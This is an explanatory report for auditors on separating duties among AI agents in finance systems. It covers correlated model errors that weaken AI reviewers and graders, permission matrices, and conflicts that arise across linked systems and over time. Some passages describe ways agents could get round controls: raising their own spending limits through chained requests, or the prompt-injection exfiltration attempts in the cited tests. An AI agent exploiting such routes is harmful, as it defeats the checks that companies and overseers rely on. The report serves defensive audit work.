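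Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes. For k models with an average correlation of φ, the number is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ), so nine models count as about 2.2 independent votes. At this correlation, adding more models could never raise the number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Human annotators disagreed on many of these items, so a "wrong" answer here is less clear-cut than a wrong invoice total.

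*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key might explain some of the shared failures. Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail together on only about 2% of problems. A company that adds more models to a panel therefore can't work out from pairs alone how often the whole panel will fail.

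An earlier and larger comparison looked at which wrong answers models choose. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choices |
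|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues calculated the 60% for Helm only from questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 60% in the invoice example is the share of all the preparer's errors that the reviewer also misses. Their comparison is more useful for showing what makes models alike. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

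*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models. It also tested models as graders, a role closer to a reviewer's. Nine judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's answers.

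Better models make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared mistakes can fall even as the remaining ones become more alike. None of these tests used invoices or commissions, and most of the models tested have since been replaced by stronger ones. An auditor shouldn't use 0.39 for a company's own agents, but the evidence is strong enough to reject an assumption of zero.

### Cross-checking with several models

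COSO suggests cross-checking outputs across "independent models" to find inconsistency, bias or drift. This is sensible, but how well it works depends on how independent the models are. Buying the reviewer's model from a different company seems to add less independence than one might hope.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false statements, using probes that read a model's judgment from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

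The reason is that accuracy matters too. Applying these correlations to the invoice example gives a rough idea:

| Reviewer | Errors that go through |
|---|---|
| Same family, wrong on 10% of invoices | 2.9% |
| Different family, wrong on 10% of invoices | 2.2% |
| Same family, wrong on 5% of invoices | 2.0% |

A more accurate reviewer from the same family would do slightly better than an equally fallible one from a different family. Both might do worse in practice, because the models in this study judged each statement separately, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's work.

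COSO also mentions comparing a model's output with that of a deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same result for the same inputs. This is usually the better check where a rule allows it. Testing whether commission exceeds margin takes two subtractions, which don't depend on either agent's training data. The result will still be wrong if someone attached the wrong purchase order to the deal.

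Some decisions need judgment, such as whether a vague invoice description matches the service the company ordered. When models disagree on these decisions, a person should look, but agreement is weak evidence that both are right. The auditor should have someone recheck a random sample of the invoices on which the agents agreed. In the invoice example, a sample of 100 would contain about three errors if the reviewer shared 60% of the preparer's errors. If their errors were independent, the sample would contain no errors more than half the time.

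Gorbett and colleagues offer another check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The auditor gives each model two opposite statements separately, such as "the company received at least the quantity billed" and "the company received less than the quantity billed". Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both statements, they share an error. In their example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check finds those 6 and misses the other 4, where the models are consistently wrong. A low count therefore doesn't prove that the models are independent, because both can be wrong without contradicting themselves.

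### Three hard cases

A preparer and a reviewer under one orchestrator count as one party if the orchestrator can control the reviewer's answer. It could do this by logging in as the reviewer, rewriting the reviewer's instructions, withholding evidence, or resubmitting a rejected invoice until it passes. The agents can count as two parties if the orchestrator only delivers the invoice and the reviewer has its own key, instructions that the orchestrator's administrators cannot change, and direct access to the order and the delivery record. A good test is whether someone with full control of the orchestrator could get a false invoice paid.

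Even then, the agents may share a model. KPMG suggests finding out whether the orchestrator can choose the model for each task. If it can, two agents that used different models during the audit may use the same one the following week.

Two agents from different vendors may use the same model. If they also have separate credentials, controlling parties and accountable people, they count as separate parties for preventing theft, so the company could let one create suppliers and the other pay them. But they should not count as two independent opinions on a judgment, such as whether a contract allows the company to record revenue now. Hidden text in an invoice might also fool both.

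Two vendors may sell agents that run on the same model under different product names. Kim and colleagues found that one model listed under Google and another listed under Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An auditor should ask each vendor which model its agent uses, then compare the two agents' errors on cases with known answers.

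Whether a human approver counts as a second party depends on what the person reads. Suppose a payroll manager approves the $20,000 commission from a summary written by the Workday agent. The summary gives the price of the deal and the new 20% rate, and correctly states that the rate follows the approved plan. The manager is a separate party for authorization, because the agent can't pay the commission alone and the company knows whom to hold responsible. But the approval does very little to check the economics of the deal, because the summary leaves out the $82,000 cost.

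COSO makes a similar distinction for controls over financial reporting. If a manager approves a match using only the AI's output, COSO calls this reliance on AI and expects the company to keep evidence such as the prompt, the configuration and the model version. If the person responsible for the control redoes the match on all or a sample of the items and documents the review, COSO does not count the approval as reliance on AI.

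The payroll manager should therefore count as a second party for catching errors only on commissions where they checked the underlying records, including the purchase order in SAP. NIST warns that too many approval requests cause consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" without thinking. To detect this, an auditor can compare the approval times with the records the manager opened. If the manager approved 60 commissions in ten minutes and opened no purchase orders, only the agent reviewed them.

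## Finding conflicting duties across systems

After deciding which accounts count as one party, an auditor needs to list everything that party can do across all the systems. *Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, guidance from the accounting firm BDO, warns that a user with no conflict in any single system may still influence multiple stages of a process that runs through several systems.

To find such conflicts, the auditor can work through five steps:

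1. Translate each system's permissions into a common list of duties.
2. Attach the duties to the identities that hold them.
3. Group the identities by controlling party.
4. Combine the duties of each group.
5. Compare each group's duties with the company's conflict rules.

### Translating permissions into duties

Translating between systems takes the most work, because each has its own names for what a user may do. *Secure Interoperation in a Multidomain Environment Employing RBAC Policies* (Shafiq, Joshi and colleagues, 2005) gives an example from local government, where an Accountant in the city clerk's office has the same authority as a Clerk in the county clerk's office. The paper recommends matching permissions instead of job titles, since a role is only a set of permissions.

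The four traditional duties (authorize, record, have custody, reconcile) make a workable common list. Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a consulting firm's paper, proposes a longer one based on COSO's eight types of AI capability. Under that list, the agent that interprets a document would be separate from the agent that posts the entry, and the posting agent could not change reference data such as a supplier's bank details. The longer list is useful where the risk lies in judgment, because "record" covers both deciding which account a cost belongs in and entering it there, and a company may want to separate the two.

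Permissions to change settings belong in the matrix too. BDO points out that someone who can alter approval paths, change tolerances or build bots may create the same weakness as a traditional conflict. For example, an employee who can't approve orders could in effect authorize an $82,000 order by raising the buying agent's limit from $50,000 to $100,000.

The auditor should list what an identity can bring about, which may be more than its settings suggest. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, examined this in three coding agents. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the work folder or reading a file of passwords, and worked out who could bring about each one. One agent, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts ordinary file editing. But in that mode it can still run commands and hand work to other agents, so without anyone's help it could bring about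 the same 537 outcomes as in its normal mode. Business systems have similar indirect routes. An agent without permission to create a supplier might still create one by uploading a spreadsheet that an overnight job imports.

### The matrix for the invented deal

For the $100,000 deal, the matrix might look like this:

| Identity | Authorize | Record | Custody | Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| svc-sales | Sale | | | |
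| svc-ledger | | Revenue | | |
| svc-buying | Purchase | | | |
| svc-pay | Commission | | | |
| All four, under one orchestrator | Sale, purchase, commission | Revenue | | |

Suppose the company has two conflict rules: no party may authorize a sale and also record its revenue, and no party may authorize both a sale and its commission. Each of the four accounts complies with both rules, but the orchestrator breaks both.

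The custody column is empty because, in this example, the company's treasury staff release the money. The reconcile column is empty because nobody compares what the deal brings in with what it costs. The conflict rules don't flag this gap because they only check for too many duties in one row.

Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, wanted security software to group all the accounts that belong to one user, so that it could separate duties between people and not just between logins. With agents, these groups can overlap. An engineer who can rewrite the orchestrator's instructions controls everything the orchestrator controls, plus whatever the engineer's own login allows. If that login can release payments, the engineer needs a separate row in the matrix, with custody filled in.

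The orchestrator's row is correct only if the orchestrator can direct all four actions. If Workday accepts commission changes only from a payroll manager's own login, the orchestrator can request a change but can't make one, and the auditor should remove "commission" from its row. A design document may be out of date, so the auditor should have someone try the change in a test system.

### How many parties a task requires

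Li and colleagues write the rule formally as ssod⟨P, k⟩, where P is the set of permissions that a sensitive task needs and k is the smallest number of users who should be able to complete it. The policy holds if no k−1 users together have every permission in P. The number k must be at least 2 and no more than the number of permissions in P.

For the invented deal, P contains four permissions: close the deal, post the revenue, order the services and set the commission. If k is 2, then k−1 is 1, so the auditor checks whether any one user holds all four. If the four accounts count as four users, each holds one permission and the policy is satisfied. If the auditor assigns all four accounts to the orchestrator, the orchestrator holds all four permissions and the policy fails. The permissions in each system are the same in both cases, so the result depends on who the auditor counts as a user.

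A policy with k = 2 still lets one party hold three of the four permissions. A dangerous pair of permissions needs its own policy, such as ssod⟨{close the deal, set the commission}, 2⟩.

Larger values of k catch combinations that are harder to see. Li and colleagues test their two conditions for Clark and Wilson's purchase, that it takes at least three people and that nobody both orders and pays, on a company with these employees:

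| Employee | Roles | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Warehouse, Finance | Confirm goods, authorize payment |
| Bob | Accounting, Quality | Record invoice, place order |
| Carl | Engineering | Place order |

Nobody can both order and pay, but Alice and Bob together hold all four permissions, so two people can complete a purchase that should take three. A reviewer who checked employees one at a time would not notice this.

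Adding agents doesn't necessarily raise the number of parties that a task requires. Chen and colleagues look for the smallest group that can bring about an outcome, and they distinguish replicating authority from separating it. A company that adds a second buying agent with the same permissions as the first has replicated authority, because either agent can place the order alone. If the second agent has to confirm the first one's orders, the company has separated authority, and the smallest group grows from one to two.

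They found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could bring about 597 of the 599 outcomes in two of its modes, but 279 of those required a reviewer as well as the agent. In its "Full Access" mode, it could bring about all 599 alone. Switching to Full Access would therefore let the agent bring about only two more outcomes, while removing the reviewer from 279. In one of the restricted modes, the reviewer is another AI model, so counting it as a separate reviewer may overstate its independence.

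### Why proving that a policy holds can be hard

Once someone has found a group of k−1 users whose permissions together violate a policy, an auditor can easily show that the policy fails by combining those permissions and comparing the result with P. To show that the policy holds, the auditor must rule out every possible group of k−1 users.

Li and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete. That means a "no" answer is quick to confirm, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every case where the answer is "yes". Their proof uses the set covering problem, which asks whether a limited number of sets can together include every item on a list. If each set is one user's permissions, the list is P and the limit is k−1, a solution is a group of users who violate the policy. A fast general method for checking these policies would therefore also give a fast method for set covering, which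 computer scientists have sought for decades.

For an auditor with 200 identities, the numbers grow as follows:

| k | Groups to check | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Single identities | 200 |
| 3 | Pairs | 19,900 |
| 4 | Triples | 1,313,400 |
| 5 | Groups of four | 64,684,950 |

A laptop can handle any of these. The problem becomes hard only when k is large, and few companies are likely to require seven different people for one purchase. Grouping identities by the party that controls them also reduces the work. If each of the 200 identities belongs to exactly one of 12 parties, k = 4 leaves only 220 groups of three parties to check.

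### Mutually exclusive roles

Most business systems check these policies only indirectly. They assign permissions to roles, such as Purchasing and Payments, and let the company declare certain roles mutually exclusive, meaning that nobody may hold them together. This is easy to check because the software looks at one user at a time and counts how many of these roles the user has. The work grows only in proportion to the number of users, roles and rules.

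A company can pass this check and still break the policy that the roles are meant to enforce. Suppose the Purchasing and Payments roles are mutually exclusive, but someone has also given the payment permission to a role called Month-End Support. An agent that holds both Purchasing and Month-End Support breaks no exclusion rule, yet it can order goods and pay for them.

Sometimes no exclusion rule can help. If an administrator creates a role called AI Operations that contains all four permissions for the invented deal, an agent with that role alone can carry out every step, and there is no second role to exclude. Li and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever k−1 roles together contain every permission in P, unless those roles inherit from other roles. In that case, the company can bar people from holding them.

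Checking whether a set of exclusion rules enforces a policy is also coNP-complete, even when every rule covers just two roles and the policy only forbids any one user from holding all the permissions. Li and colleagues call this result "quite surprising" because many researchers had taken this use of exclusion rules for granted.

The same paper offers a practical workaround, which is to translate the question into a standard logic problem for which good software solvers already exist. The solver tries to give one imaginary user a set of roles that includes every permission in P without breaking any exclusion rule. If it succeeds, the auditor has a specific example to show management, such as "Purchasing plus Month-End Support". If it proves that no such set exists, the rules are sufficient. Most cases in practice are much easier than the worst case.

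The company also needs to run the solver only when it changes what roles contain or how they inherit from one another. Hiring someone or adding an agent requires only the easy check. This would save a lot of work at the European bank that Li and colleagues cite, which has about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles.

### Safe systems that become unsafe when linked

So far the auditor has combined permissions under one controlling party. Problems can also arise when no party controls everything but an agent in one system can trigger an agent in another. Computer scientists studied a similar problem in the 1990s, when organizations began to connect their databases.

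Gong and Qian, in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, set out two principles for linking systems:

- Autonomy: anything that a system allows on its own, it must still allow after the link.
- Security: anything that a system forbids on its own must remain forbidden after the link.

They illustrate the second principle with a merger. In a research organization, Alice supervises Bob and can read his files, but he can't read hers. A corporation buys the organization. Charles is a vice president there, and his secretary Diana can read his files. After the merger, someone lets Charles read Alice's files and lets Bob read Diana's. With an arrow for "can read", the graph is:

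```
Research organization:  Alice → Bob
Corporation:            Diana → Charles
New links:              Charles → Alice
                        Bob → Diana

Resulting path:         Bob → Diana → Charles → Alice
```

Bob can now access Alice's files through Diana and Charles. Each organization was safe before the merger, and either new link alone would have been harmless.

The same method works for agents if the arrow means "can set off an action by". In an invented example, SAP blocks the buying agent from changing its own purchasing limit, and a settings agent does that instead. In a separate help-desk system, an intake agent passes requests to a workflow agent. The company then lets the buying agent file help-desk requests and the workflow agent send instructions to the settings agent. The buying agent can now get its limit raised by filing a request, and the change will appear in SAP's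 log as a routine one by the settings agent.

Software can easily find these paths by tracing everything each identity can reach, then checking whether that includes anything the identity's own system forbids. The number of steps grows at most with the cube of the number of identities, so 200 identities take at most about eight million steps.

Deciding which links to cut is harder. Removing every link is safe, but then no transaction can cross systems. Gong and Qian prove that finding a safe arrangement that keeps as many links as possible is NP-complete. In *Reasoning About Secure Interoperation Using Soft Constraints*, Bistarelli, Foley and O'Sullivan propose giving such problems to constraint solvers, which search for a solution that satisfies a list of conditions. They note that people use these solvers on many real problems even though the worst cases are intractable.

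An auditor may save time if the systems form a star, with every system linked only to a central one. Gong and Qian prove that if each of those links is safe when checked separately, so is the whole network. The same holds for any layout without a loop, but not for a ring. If a company links its systems through one orchestrator but its Salesforce agent also sends data straight to Workday, there is a loop, and the auditor has to check the whole network.

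The security principle protects only bans that already exist inside one system. Gong and Qian permit any new access between systems unless someone has explicitly listed it as forbidden. Salesforce has no rule about who may set commissions, because it doesn't set them, and Workday has no rule about who may close deals. One orchestrator could therefore close a deal and set the commission on it while all four systems satisfied both principles. Somebody has to write the conflict rules that cross systems, and no platform's security team is the obvious choice.

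Shafiq and colleagues extended this work to roles and segregation of duties. In their example, a county treasurer's office lets its tax collection manager act as an assessment clerk or a billing clerk, but never both at once. The office then links its roles with those of the county clerk's office:

1. The tax collection manager gets all the permissions of the clerk's property tax manager.
2. The property tax manager gets all the permissions of the treasurer's assessment clerk.

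The tax collection manager now has the assessment clerk's permissions through the other office, and can take on the billing clerk's role at the same time. Removing either link would fix this. The researchers write the rules as inequalities and use an optimization program to choose which links to drop while keeping as much useful access as possible.

Each arrow in a graph of this kind connects one thing to one other thing, so the graph cannot show that an action needs two permissions together. Paying a fake supplier, for example, might require both a supplier record and an approved invoice. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents may together be able to reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone, and that a graph of single arrows cannot represent this. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about the underlying problem for decades.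 Of 900 recorded agent tasks from public test collections, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several earlier results together, though most such steps are presumably harmless.

Spera's remedy is to start with the permissions of the whole group, add everything they jointly make possible, and repeat until nothing new appears. The auditor can then check the final list for forbidden results. This calculation is fast and is a sensible way to carry out the fourth step of the mapping procedure when some permissions lead to others.

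### Permissions held at different times

All of these checks examine permissions at a single moment, so they can miss conflicts that arise over time. Li and colleagues describe a case in which Bob has permission to order goods and places an order. An administrator then removes that permission and gives him permission to authorize payments, and Bob authorizes payment for his own order. No check of his current permissions would have shown a conflict, because he never held both at once.

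For an employee, this takes a job change. For an agent, it can happen several times a day. Security specialists often recommend giving agents narrow permissions that expire quickly, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers such permissions strongest when they apply to one object, last a limited time and leave a record. This limits the damage from a stolen credential, but it also leaves an access review with almost nothing to look at. Suppose an invoice agent has the following day:

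| Time | Permission | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:05 | Create suppliers | Creates supplier S-310 |
| 11:00–11:05 | Enter invoices | Enters an invoice for $9,000 from S-310 |
| 15:00–15:05 | Approve payments | Approves the invoice |

The agent holds at least one permission for 15 of the day's 1,440 minutes. A reviewer who checked at a random moment would have about a 1% chance of seeing any permission and no chance of seeing two together. BDO similarly warns that people's temporary access can create conflicts between reviews.

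To find conflicting duties, the software checks what each party has already done to the same transaction. Simon and Zurko call this history-based separation of duty. They describe the history as a three-dimensional grid of users, actions and objects, where each cell records whether that user performed that action on that object. When the agent tries to approve the invoice at 15:00, the software looks up who entered it, finds that the same agent did, and blocks the approval.

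An auditor can run the same check afterward on the joined record of a transaction. The auditor should first replace each account with the party that controls it, because two agents under one orchestrator could approve each other's invoices while each account's history showed no conflict.

Some systems try to separate duties by forbidding a user to activate two conflicting roles in the same login session. Li and colleagues argue that this doesn't enforce segregation of duties, because the user can log out, log in again with the other role and finish the task. Many agents routinely switch sessions because they start a new one for every task.

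Muruaga (2026, *Bounded Agents*) built a check that runs before each action an agent takes. Software outside the AI model compares the requested action with everything the agents have done so far in the session, and refuses it if the combination is on a forbidden list. For instance, an agent that has read a confidential document can't then send an email outside the company.

Muruaga tested the software by inserting a malicious action directly after an agent's first legitimate one, so that the result wouldn't depend on whether the model could be tricked. In the AgentDojo test collection, the software cut the success rate of attempts to send data out from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four areas tested. It also blocked all 544 data-stealing cases in another collection, InjecAgent. However, the checks reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points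 in one setting and 13.9 in another.

The history covers only one session, and the list of forbidden combinations has to be complete. The invoice agent's three actions would probably fall in three separate sessions, so the software would allow them all. The company could avoid this by keeping the history with the invoice. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) describes an existing approach like this, in which the decision depends on an object's whole history and not just its label, and says that research on agents has not yet fully incorporated it. The approach would work only if the invoice kept the same identifier through every handoff.

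### False alarms and compensating controls

A permission matrix for a large company will probably show more conflicts than anyone can fix, and many of them will be harmless. Simon and Zurko consider static separation, which bars a person from ever holding two conflicting roles, too rigid for real organizations. An employee may have good reason to create some purchase orders and approve others, and the risk is that they approve their own.

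Some false alarms are unavoidable with mutually exclusive roles. Suppose a purchase needs one permission from each of four roles (Engineering, Warehouse, Accounting and Finance) and should take at least three people. The company could enforce this by forbidding anyone to hold two of the last three roles. If one employee holds both Warehouse and Accounting, a second holds Finance and a third holds Engineering, the purchase still takes three people, as required, but the software reports the first employee. Choosing a different set of three roles would cause false alarms elsewhere. Li and colleagues prove that no set of exclusion rules matches the policy exactly when the required number of people is more than two but less than the number of roles.

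Orchestrators cause another kind of false alarm. If the auditor treats everything under an orchestrator as one party, every transaction it touches is flagged as a conflict, including the thousands that were handled properly. Checking the orchestrator's limits and scope before reporting these conflicts can rule some of them out. For example, an orchestrator that can order services only for the German office and approve invoices only for the Canadian one holds both duties, but never for the same purchase.

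BDO suggests ranking conflicts by the amount of money involved, the exposure to fraud, the number of transactions and the effect on operations. A history check can refine the ranking. If the matrix shows 40 conflicts and the logs show that, in six of them, a party used both permissions on the same transaction, the auditor should start with those six. The other 34 still matter, because an agent that has never combined two permissions may do so later.

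Where a company can't separate the duties, it can use a compensating control, which reduces the risk in another way. BDO lists independent review, exception monitoring, supervisor approval and reconciliation. It says the main question is whether the company understands the conflict, has deliberately accepted it and has taken effective steps to reduce the risk.

It is worth checking who performs such a control before accepting it, since a reconciliation by another agent under the same orchestrator adds little assurance. Uniqus Consultech warns about an agent that prepares a reconciliation and then drafts the memo reviewing it, and so produces evidence about its own work.

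The control also has to address the harm in question. A manager who approves every large purchase in SAP might stop a fraudulent order but would not prevent an excessive commission. Timing also matters. A monthly comparison of commissions with margins would reveal the $2,000 loss on the invented deal, but by then the salesperson may have the money, and getting it back is awkward and sometimes impossible.

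### What the matrix misses in the PwC case

Acciarri and Sullivan advise companies to assess the combined actions of several agents across the whole chain, and ask whether a company would detect a conflict that exists only in the combination. The mapping procedure makes this assessment. The orchestrator in their case would have failed the check if the company had run it before launch and had written a rule against authorizing both a sale and its commission.

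But the matrix would have shown the same conflict for every deal. It contains no prices, costs or commissions, so it could not have distinguished the 87 loss-making deals from the profitable ones. Nor would separating the duties necessarily have prevented the losses. For the invented deal, the possibilities are:

| Arrangement | One party holds all four permissions? | Company loses $2,000? |
|---|---|---|
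| One orchestrator, no comparison of commission with margin | Yes | Yes |
| Four independent parties, no comparison | No | Yes |
| One orchestrator that holds back any commission above the margin | Yes | No |
| Four independent parties, one of which holds back any commission above the margin | No | No |

Separation is still useful, because whoever controls a single orchestrator could turn off the comparison. But if a company responded to the PwC case by splitting its orchestrator into four, it would pass the segregation test and still lose money on the same deals.

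An auditor can learn a little more from the matrix by reading down the columns as well as across the rows. A full row means that one party may have too much power, while an empty column may mean that nobody is doing a necessary job. In the invented deal, the reconcile column is empty. Giving someone permission to see both the SAP costs and the Workday commissions isn't enough to fill it, because that person might never compare them. The auditor has to test the chain rule itself to find out whether anyone compares them before the commission goes out.

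## What tests of individual agents cannot show

The company with the $100,000 deal could have tested each of its four agents before launch and seen every test pass. These would be component tests, which check one agent, system or control in isolation. More of them would not have prevented the loss, because no single agent caused it.

### The argument

The case against relying on component tests alone runs as follows:

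1. A component test shows that a part meets its own specification, given the inputs that the testers assumed.
2. The harm is a property of the combination.
3. No part's specification mentions the harm.
4. Every part can therefore pass its tests while the whole fails.

To test the Workday agent, for example, testers would give it a deal number, a price and an employee number, and check that the commission follows the approved plan. They would not give it the cost of outside services, because the agent doesn't receive that in normal use.

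The harm comes from the combination of the agents' actions. After paying the $20,000 commission, the company keeps $20,000 if outside services cost $60,000 but loses $2,000 if they cost $82,000. The Workday agent receives the same inputs and produces the same output in both cases, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by examining that agent alone.

The claim that no specification mentions the harm is the weakest premise, because a company can make it false. Somebody could send the cost to the Workday agent and write a limit into its specification, which a component test could then check. But that person would first have to think of the chain rule, which concerns the whole deal. The argument also shows only that the whole can fail, without estimating how often it will.

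Spera proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone. A company that checks only the individual agents therefore has no formal guarantee about the whole system, however carefully it designs them. In Spera's model, adding an agent can only increase what the group can do, so the model cannot represent a reviewer who blocks a payment. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026) applies the model to a telecom company whose billing agent and payment agent are safe separately but unsafe together. Testing those two agents together would reveal the problem. The paper also states that every pair of agents is safe, which contradicts its own example.

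### What component tests do establish

A result for one agent can still hold when that agent runs alongside others. In *On Adversary Models and Compositional Security*, Datta, Franklin and colleagues call a property local if it concerns only one program's own actions, and show that local properties still hold when programs are combined. "The SAP agent never places an order above its limit" is a local property. If it holds for the agent alone, it still holds when three other agents run beside it, as long as none of them can change the limit or use the SAP agent's account.

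Datta and colleagues also give an example of a property that can fail when another program is added. Program A sends a message to program B, and B sends back an acknowledgment. When only these two are running, an acknowledgment from B means that B received the message. If a third program can send acknowledgments under B's name, A may receive one for a message that never reached B, even though B works exactly as before. A finance department has the same problem when an approval from svc-finance could come from any of several agents.

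Component tests also find ordinary faults with little effort. An agent that misreads invoices will misread them in a transaction chain too, and the fault is much easier to discover by testing one agent on a stack of invoices than by testing four connected systems. When a chain fails, good component results help the auditor narrow down the cause.

### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon together produced a result that neither would have produced alone. The case predates agents built on language models. The biologist Michael Eisen described it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

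Eisen's lab wanted *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen watched the prices and worked out how the two sellers' programs were setting them. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

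Both rules make some business sense. Eisen thought profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. He guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy a copy elsewhere if a customer ordered one, so it needed a higher price to cover the purchase. He inferred all this from the listings and never saw either program.

The numbers support his account. Dividing $2,198,177.95 by $1,730,045.91 gives 1.270589. A full round multiplies each price by both factors, and 0.9983 × 1.270589 is about 1.2684, so prices rose by nearly 27% per round. Starting from the prices Eisen first saw, the next three rounds are:

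| Round | profnath's new price | bordeebook's new price |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,045.91 | $2,198,177.95 |
| 1 | $2,194,441.05 | $2,788,232.66 |
| 2 | $2,783,492.66 | $3,536,675.16 |
| 3 | $3,530,662.81 | $4,486,021.33 |

The day after he first saw the listings, Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57, which is 41 cents more than the calculation gives for round 2. After ten rounds, the calculation gives about $23,698,697, within $50 of the peak on April 18. Rounding in the two multipliers could explain these small differences.

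Testing each pricing program alone would have revealed nothing strange. If the rival's price stays at $50, profnath's program sets a price of $49.92 and bordeebook's sets one of $63.53, and neither goes any higher. Prices keep rising only when each program responds to the other and the product of their multipliers exceeds one. Because profnath's program multiplies its rival's price by 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% would be enough to cause this.

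On April 19, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. If both programs had kept using the same multipliers, bordeebook's price would have passed $23 million again after 51 rounds, or about seven weeks at one round a day.

Eisen pointed out that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A maximum price in either one would have stopped the spiral, so a better specification for one program could have protected the whole system. The sellers were also separate businesses, and neither could test both programs. A company that runs all four of its agents has less justification for not testing them together.

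### One weak agent or a bad combination

Many of the failures reported in studies of AI agent teams begin with a mistake by one agent. A better test of that agent could have found the mistake, so these failures don't show that combining agents creates problems that individual tests can't find.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), published by Australia's Gradient Institute, states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." In one of its examples, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K. A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery. The second agent spreads the error, but testing the first agent alone on a few bar charts might have caught it.

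Reid and colleagues identify six ways a team of agents can fail. The closest to the invented deal is what they call mixed motive dynamics, in which each agent pursues a sensible goal of its own and the joint result is poor. They analyze the risks but do not measure how often any of the six failures occurs.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, come closer to a real company's arrangements. They built a simulated organization with 11 agents in six departments, gave each agent access only to the tools for its role, and set 300 tasks. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of them. Forty of the tasks were longer workflows made up of several parts:

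| Model used for the agents | Parts completed | Whole workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.33% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.17% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.67% | 5% |

Stronger models have since come out, so these rates are probably too low for a company's current agents. The gap between the columns is also weaker evidence of interaction than it looks, because in this benchmark a part passes only if every agent involved in it passes, and once one part fails, all later parts count as failures. If three agents each work correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will succeed only 51% of the time.

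In a more informative comparison from the same study, the agent that maintains the knowledge base did considerably better when it started a task than when it received one from another agent. The two sets of tasks may have differed, but Yu and colleagues traced many of the failures on received tasks to missing handoffs, incomplete content or incorrect context. Sometimes the agent had to publish an article without receiving the text.

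If one agent sends a request to another without the text the receiver needs, the mistake is arguably the sender's. A component test can catch the omission if the sender's specification lists what it must pass on. If the specification only requires the sender to make a request, the sender passes its test without including the text, and the receiver passes its own test whenever testers supply the text.

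*AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing business AI systems, warns that every agent may handle its assigned task correctly even when the orchestrator has assigned the wrong task or put the tasks in the wrong order. Tests of those agents would miss the error, but the orchestrator is also a component, so a test of its assignments might catch it.

An auditor could sort the failures this way:

| Failure | Would a test of one part find it? |
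|---|---|
| Forecasting agent reads 10.5K as 105K | Yes, if the test includes charts |
| Agent passes on a task without the text it needs | Only if the sender's specification requires the text |
| Orchestrator assigns the wrong task | Possibly, in a test of the orchestrator |
| Two sellers' prices spiral | Not unless a specification sets a maximum price |
| Commission exceeds margin | Not unless a specification requires a check against cost |

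### How much the studies measure interaction

In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest removing the interaction between agents to see whether a failure remains. If a single agent fails just as often, the problem was already present in that agent. The combination is responsible if the failure appears only when agents work together. Some failures, such as collusion, require more than one agent, so researchers have to keep the team and change how its members interact.

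A high failure rate in a team of agents doesn't show that teamwork caused the failures, and few researchers make the comparisons that would test this. The survey found 21 evaluations of failures that could also occur with a single agent, and only six included a single-agent run. Of 36 evaluations of failures that require several agents, 12 varied the relation between the agents. These works mostly concern attacks, but studies of ordinary mistakes have the same weakness.

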